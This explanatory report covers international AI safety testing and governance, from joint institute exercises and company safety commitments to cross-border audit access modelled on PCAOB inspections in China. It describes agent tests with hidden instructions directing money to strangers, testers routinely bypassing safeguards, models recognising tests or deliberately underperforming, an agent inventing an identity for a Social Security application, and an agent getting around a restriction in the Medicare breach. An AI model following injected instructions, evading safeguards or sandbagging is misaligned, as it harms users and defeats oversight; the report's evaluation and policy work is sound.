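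Translation caused problems that graders could not fix. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping would have been legal there. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture and running every test several times. Their own results come from one run per language, often with few reviewers.

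### The third test: agents

The third exercise, which the network presented in Vancouver in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. The United States was again absent, although the testers used an American implementation of one benchmark. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on hacking.

To test for fraud and leaks, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools for sending email or moving money. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but led the agent to a hidden instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks, ignored the hidden instructions and completed the innocent work safely.

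Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found average pass rates of about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open one. These rates are far below those of the chatbot test, but they measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not use the tools on an innocent task. About 30% of innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution.

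AI graders did worse here too. Two disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented an identity and used it to submit a Social Security application, while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. The testers concluded that they needed more realistic tools and should grade each step an agent takes as well as the outcome.

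Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking exercises. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the office took part. The three teams first matched their setups, then varied one setting at a time, such as the agent's tools, its instructions, the randomness of its answers or the amount of text it could process.

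The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any of these settings. One model reached its text limit on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model was mostly repeating unproductive steps. This may not hold for newer models, which can work usefully for much longer.

The number of attempts also mattered. On the easier benchmark, about half of the tasks were ones that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others. If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

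1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

An attacker can keep trying, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model is safe. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so institutes with small budgets can reasonably stop after five.

### No known test of an unreleased frontier model

The public record doesn't show that any of the three exercises tested an unreleased frontier model. The first two exercises and the hacking part of the third used models that anyone could download. The fraud and leak tests included an unnamed closed model, but Seah and colleagues do not describe it as unreleased. Open models suited the exercises because every team could run the same version, but the network has little joint experience with the models that worry governments most.

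Access to those models comes through separate deals. In November 2024, TIME reported that the American and British institutes alone had evaluated a model's biological and cyber abilities and found that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's government to hold technical exchanges on evaluating its models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. The agreement is voluntary, like Britain's. Britain's role as coordinator of the network did not protect its access to American models in September.

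Institutes also make agreements with each other. Canada and South Korea agreed in July 2026 to exchange information on risks, methods and evaluations. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026), the head of the Korean institute said the institute saw itself "not as a regulator" but as a guide. Such agreements let institutes share techniques, but they do not give two institutes a right of access to a model if neither already has one.

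### The July 2026 guidance

As coordinator, Britain promised to turn the members' shared lessons into detailed guidance during 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, listed what members agreed on, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and separate reporting of each test. Members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

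*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks and let software grade the answers. It covers the process from choosing a benchmark to finding errors in the results. Members completed the guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July.

Its advice on comparability addresses the disagreement over reading scores in 2024. Evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide the abilities of another. They should record every change and check an AI grader against human judgments on a sample of answers.

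The guidance is not binding, but it could support binding rules. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to remain valid outside test conditions. Institutes on both sides of the Atlantic have endorsed the guidance's method for simple tests, which evaluators working under the Code can now use.

The document does not address most of what went wrong in 2026. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, how to interpret results, and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The Medicare breach involved an agent's propensity to get around a restriction, so an evaluator who followed the guidance perfectly might have found no sign of the danger. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention in the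 next round.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments come closest to a worldwide rule on catastrophic risk. Sixteen companies accepted them in May 2024, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep a risk below its threshold. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

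The companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from others where they think it appropriate. They need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the checks. They promise to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise by briefing the US government, without telling the Australian government anything.

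Many companies missed the deadline for publishing a framework. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, still had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Companies with no framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* include France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. IBM only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

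Most of the companies with the most advanced models did publish frameworks, which matters more than the overall count. But a company can publish a framework without binding itself to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Commitments were so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. The researchers work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter rules, but they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

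Companies had a similar record on earlier promises. Theft of model weights is a greater danger than unmarked AI-generated content, but one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had done worst at securing weights and best at marking content.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Canada and Japan signed later, but China has not signed. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it did not have enough ratifications at the end of 2025.

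The treaty requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people design and use AI. It doesn't mention extinction or weapons. A model that helped someone seize power would threaten everything the treaty protects, so a government could use the treaty as a basis for rules on catastrophic risk, but the treaty doesn't require such rules.

The treaty's exceptions cover much of the most dangerous work. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defense. Research on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition is more useful than the research exemption in the EU's AI Act, because the treaty could cover a test in which an agent might break into hospital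 records.

The treaty leaves enforcement to each state. Governments choose how to meet their duties regarding private companies and report their progress to a conference of the parties. The conference can discuss those reports but can't inspect laboratories. Even if every signatory had ratified the treaty, Australia could not have used it to obtain OpenAI's records.

### The summits and the United Nations

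Governments were more willing to discuss catastrophe at the first AI summits than at later ones. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed in Seoul six months later to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China did not sign the Seoul declaration but did sign the statement at the next summit, in Paris. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, which contained no shared thresholds.

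The India AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, focused on access to AI and its benefits for developing countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Leading companies made new promises, mainly to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Better language testing would address a weakness that the institutes had found, but the summit set no limits on dangerous models and gave no one the right to examine them. In a session on science, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said human control should be "a technical reality, not a slogan", according to Voice&Data's *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (2026).

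The UN has created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers, who assess evidence on AI's risks and benefits but don't prescribe policy. Governments meet each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss policy. The panel published its first assessment on July 1, 2026, and the dialogue first met in Geneva later that month. Both include China, but the institutes' network does not. Neither body deals with military AI or has power over companies. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

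On the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in September, after the summer's incidents, the leaders of Finland and Norway called for control of frontier models. More than 20 countries backed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). The call shows that governments want more than shared science, but it places no duty on developers.

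### Shared methods or shared powers first

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found, argues for starting with science. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares present policymaking to regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. Finlay wants to strengthen the institutes' network and link it to the UN panel. The 2024 test supports Finlay's argument, since three competent teams could not at first agree on how well a model did grade-school math.

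Finlay's main example, aviation, is less helpful to the argument. In 1944, before they had settled how to measure safety, governments signed a treaty that created a body to set common standards and obliged each state to follow them or report where it differed. However, compulsory international audits of how states oversee aviation began only in 1999, 55 years later.

The opposing worry is that voluntary arrangements let governments appear to act while they put off binding rules. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. California and the EU have since built their rules around the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul, so the promises seem to have made legislation easier there. But Britain, which co-hosted that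 summit and now coordinates the network, still has no frontier AI law.

Only some regulatory powers require countries to agree on testing methods first. A government that wants to ban models above a certain score needs a test that gives the same score in every country, and no such test exists for agents. Recognizing another country's audits would also require agreed methods. But governments don't need a benchmark to require a developer to warn a foreign government promptly when the developer's agent breaks into that government's systems, or to preserve the agent's records for investigators.

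Waiting for better methods could also keep the institutes from developing them. Most of what the institutes have learned together came from testing models that were already public. They would need early access to the newest models, and the developers' records of how those models behaved, to find out whether their methods work on a model that recognizes tests or deliberately underperforms.

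## How financial inspectors gained access across borders, and what an AI audit would need

Financial inspectors once faced much the same obstacle as the AI institutes. The records they needed were in another country, and its government wouldn't give them access. For more than a decade, China stopped American inspectors from examining the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. It agreed to inspections in 2022, less than two years after Congress passed a law that could have forced those companies off American stock exchanges.

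### What China refused to allow

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors review completed audits to check whether the accounting firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't repeat the audit. The board's powers also cover foreign accounting firms whose clients sell shares in the United States. A board member recalled in the speech *Financial Statement Auditors* that lawmakers thought exempting foreign firms would leave a significant loophole.

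Other countries also had secrecy rules, but the board had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues report on China Hong Kong determinations*. China resisted, citing national security and confidentiality (Borneo Bulletin's *Chinese firms delisting risk eases with US audit data access*). Its officials insisted on reviewing auditors' work papers, the records of their evidence, before the American inspectors saw them. The inspectors could hardly accept this, because they would have had no way to know what the officials had removed.

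### The threat of delisting

Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, the board had to decide each year whether a foreign authority was preventing it from inspecting fully. If it found this three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission would have to ban trading in companies that used the affected auditors. The board made its first finding against China in 2021, so about 200 companies faced a ban as early as 2024.

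On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It gave the Americans three rights:

- They alone choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- They can see complete work papers and keep information as needed.
- They can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on an audit they are examining.

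The board's chair, Erica Williams, said the real test would be whether China kept its word. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks that autumn on inspections and investigations in Hong Kong, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*. The PCAOB reported that they saw unredacted papers and gave no advance notice of which audits they would choose, including those of large state-owned companies. On December 15 the board withdrew its findings against China. That month Congress also changed the law so that a new refusal would lead to a ban after two years instead of three.

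The American announcements don't cover how inspectors handle state secrets. Chinese rules, however, require a company to get official approval before giving its auditor documents that contain them, so most secrets should never reach the work papers. When China's securities regulator signed the protocol, it said the Americans would receive papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. This is more restrictive than the "direct access" to staff that Williams described, but each side was probably describing the same compromise in the way that suited its audience at home.

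### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published the first results in May 2023. It had reviewed four audits by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. In all four KPMG audits and three of the PwC audits, inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. CFO Dive reported that the flaws concerned revenue, goodwill, journal entries, the testing of internal controls and the auditors' independence.

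A failure rate of seven in eight doesn't mean that seven companies had published false accounts. The sample was tiny, and Williams said the results resembled those of first inspections in other countries. But the auditors were famous firms working to decades-old standards, so the first inspections of AI auditors will probably find at least as many problems.

The board then fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million in November 2023 (PCAOB, *All International Updates*). In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

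The arrangement still works in 2026, but it needs constant attention. The board's budget fell 9.4% this year to $362.1 million (Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026)), though a board member said the budget would support inspections in China and Hong Kong at current levels. In October, Demetrios Logothetis became the first head of the board to visit mainland China, where he observed inspectors in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington is scrutinizing the agreement more closely. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), continued full access remains the key to cooperation.

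Companies have also avoided the firms at the center of the dispute by hiring auditors outside China. In the fourth year of inspections, about 70 mainland Chinese companies had listed in the United States by the time of the board member's speech, and most of them used auditors outside China. The board can inspect those auditors too, and it planned to watch them closely.

### What carries over to AI

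PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the 2020 law for the board's success. The board had reason to flatter Congress, but the timing supports the claim, since years of talks had failed before the law existed. The law's ban was also nearly automatic, so American officials didn't have to decide each year whether enforcing it was worth a quarrel with Beijing. The European Commission does have to decide whether restricting an American model is worth a quarrel with Washington, and companies know this.

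An AI version of the protocol would let a foreign regulator choose which models and incidents to examine, read the test results and logs in full, and question the people who approved a release. Australian officials had none of these rights after the Medicare breach. The regulator might not need access to the model if a competent auditor had already examined it, because the regulator could inspect the auditor's files, as the PCAOB does. This works only if the auditor has kept files, and Illinois will let developers forbid their auditors to take notes or copies, which could leave a later inspector with very few records.

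Market access has limits as leverage. Two weeks before China signed the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited thin trading and the cost of complying with listing rules, but leaving also meant that inspectors could not select their future audits for review. A developer can likewise keep its most sensitive model out of foreign markets, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

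The home government's interests also differ. China had to weigh some secrecy against its companies' access to American capital, while the US government would weigh the secrecy of models it regards as strategic assets against its companies' sales in Europe. It might well choose secrecy. In June it cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, although no one had threatened it.

Secrets are also harder to protect in an AI audit than in a financial one. A Chinese company can usually keep state secrets out of the papers it gives an accountant. An AI developer can't withhold the weights, which are themselves the secret, because the tester needs to run them. Someone who copied the weights would have the product itself, rather than the information about a business found in an auditor's papers, and could strip out its safeguards.

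Publishing an AI audit's results can also be dangerous. The PCAOB publishes its inspection reports, which don't help anyone build a weapon, but a report on how testers got a model to plan a biological attack could help someone repeat it. The public version would have to be limited to a summary. The full report would go to a small group of officials, and the home government would want a say in choosing them.

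Finally, the PCAOB's inspectors could compare each audit with detailed written standards, whereas Brundage and colleagues write that no accepted set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is detailed enough. This lack of standards is less of an obstacle to checking facts, such as whether a company ran a test it claims to have run.

### Where nuclear inspections are a better guide

Finance offers little help in finding an AI model that nobody has declared. A listed company has to publish accounts, so inspectors know which audits exist, but a developer could train a model in secret. Nuclear inspectors discovered a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside the sites it let them visit. Governments responded in 1997 with a template agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency visit undeclared places at short notice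 and take environmental samples. The host country may cover sensitive equipment, as long as inspectors can still verify what they came to check.

The AI equivalent of accounting for uranium would be to account for computing power, since a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. But uranium leaves traces that a swab can pick up, whereas someone can carry a finished model out of a building on a drive. The five weapon states recognized by the nuclear treaty, including the United States and China, also accept inspections only voluntarily, at civilian sites. If AI followed that pattern, the strictest checks would fall on countries that don't build frontier models.

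### Assurance levels and an inspector of auditors

Miles Brundage, the lead author of the frontier auditing paper, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies. The paper's four levels of assurance are meant to show how far anyone should trust a result. Its cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Estimated cost | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
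|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models |
| 2, moderate | $1 million or more | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; a long cover-up |
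| 3, high | Several million dollars a year | The company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| 4, very high | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models as one of the first level 1 audits. They thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026 and, with heavy investment, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027. Those last two dates look optimistic now, because the White House accord promised auditors and nobody has yet settled even what they should measure.

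A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than money. A $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The PCAOB's first Chinese inspections involved 30 inspectors and lasted nine weeks. If all of them stayed throughout, that was roughly 270 staff-weeks, or about 34 for each audit reviewed, though some of that time went to investigations. Inspections on that scale would occupy most of the EU AI Office's 38 safety staff for two months.

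A rating could also mislead people. Much of the public believes that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, which auditors have never promised, and a developer could advertise a level 1 audit as proof that its model is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its level and limits, and that its conclusions expire when the model or the company's practices change enough. News headlines could still leave out these limits, but a regulator would have grounds to correct a company that did so.

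The paper also proposes a body like the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and revoke the credentials of firms that skimp on audits. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members so that no single government could control it. The US government might refuse to let foreign appointees supervise firms that hold American secrets. But a shared board isn't essential, since China admitted inspectors from the PCAOB, an American body, without getting a seat on its board. Each government could instead inspect the auditors whose reports it relies on, if it had an agreement like the 2022 protocol.

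### Accepting another country's audit

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's audit in place of its own. Without it, a developer that sells a model in ten countries could face ten audits, and each would give another group of people access to its secrets. To recognize each other's audits, governments need a common standard, confidence in each other's supervision of auditors, and a rule on who may see the full report.

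Drug inspections show that governments can rely on each other's inspectors. The United States and the EU first agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they didn't carry out that part of the deal. They tried again in 2017, and the American regulator finished assessing the EU countries' inspectorates in 2019. The process took about two decades, even between friendly governments inspecting an old industry. Governments still have few AI audits to recognize, since the first compulsory ones, in Illinois, are more than a year away.

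When countries rely on one regulator's checks, they can all inherit the same mistake. Other countries' aviation regulators relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and American officials had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people. A frontier model with a missed flaw could reach far more countries within a day of release.

Europe's response to the crashes suggests a way to limit that danger. Its regulator did its own review before letting the plane fly again, but still relied partly on American certification. An AI agreement could similarly let the EU accept most of an American audit, repeat a sample of the tests, and do a full evaluation after a serious incident. The EU would use the audit as evidence but decide for itself whether the model could stay on the market.

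### Testing a model without taking it away

Outside testers can examine a model without taking its weights off-site. They can work in a locked room at the developer's office, on computers the company supplies and monitors. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement, in which a small "clean team" reads a rival's secrets and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Testers can also work remotely through a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see inside it.

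An enclave can protect both the developer and the testers. The developer doesn't want testers to copy the model, and the testers don't want the developer to see their questions, because the developer could train its next model to pass. Questions about pathogens may also be sensitive. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. The trial used only small models that weren't in commercial use, and Brundage and colleagues say the method needs to become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models.

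Any new way to access a model is also a new way to steal it, and developers can object on those grounds. But testing on the company's own premises adds less risk than sending a copy abroad, and the company already lets its own staff work with the model. Background checks and splitting sensitive material among several testers would reduce the risk further.

Even with secure rooms, British or European inspectors would need a license if the US government again put export controls on a model, as it did in June. Washington and the inspectors' government could agree on a standing license for named inspectors, who would sign confidentiality agreements and face prosecution for leaks. The license would have to remain valid during a dispute, or inspectors could lose access when they most needed it, as British testers reportedly did in September.

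### Proving a claim without showing the weights

Cryptography might let a developer prove one fact about a model while keeping everything else secret. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the model's weights. If the developer later changes even one of the weights, the model will no longer match the commitment. The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about the model is true without revealing the information behind it.

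Suppose an auditor in London tests a model on March 1 and records its fingerprint. On June 1 the company could prove that the model answering customers in Berlin has the same fingerprint. German officials would then know that the London results applied to the product on sale, though neither they nor the auditor would have seen the weights. The proof wouldn't cover the filters and instructions around the model, which can greatly change its behavior, unless the company had fingerprinted those too.

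Researchers are developing such proofs for properties like privacy and fairness, but the proofs take too much computation to use on frontier models at scale. Other proposals rely on hardware. Chips could sign records of their activity, which would help inspectors look for undeclared training. A data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction, could send a regulator a few agreed figures from a data center without letting anyone send commands back in.

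These methods verify narrow claims, and a company could prove every one of them about its declared model while running a worse one elsewhere. Proof that a model passed a weak test is also only as informative as the test. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine the technology with cheaper methods, such as unannounced visits, interviews, and rewards for employees who report hidden computing power. Governments could adopt interviews soonest. American inspectors gained the right to question auditors in China in 2022 through a signed protocol, without new technology. An engineer who knows about an undeclared model can likewise describe it without handing over its weights.
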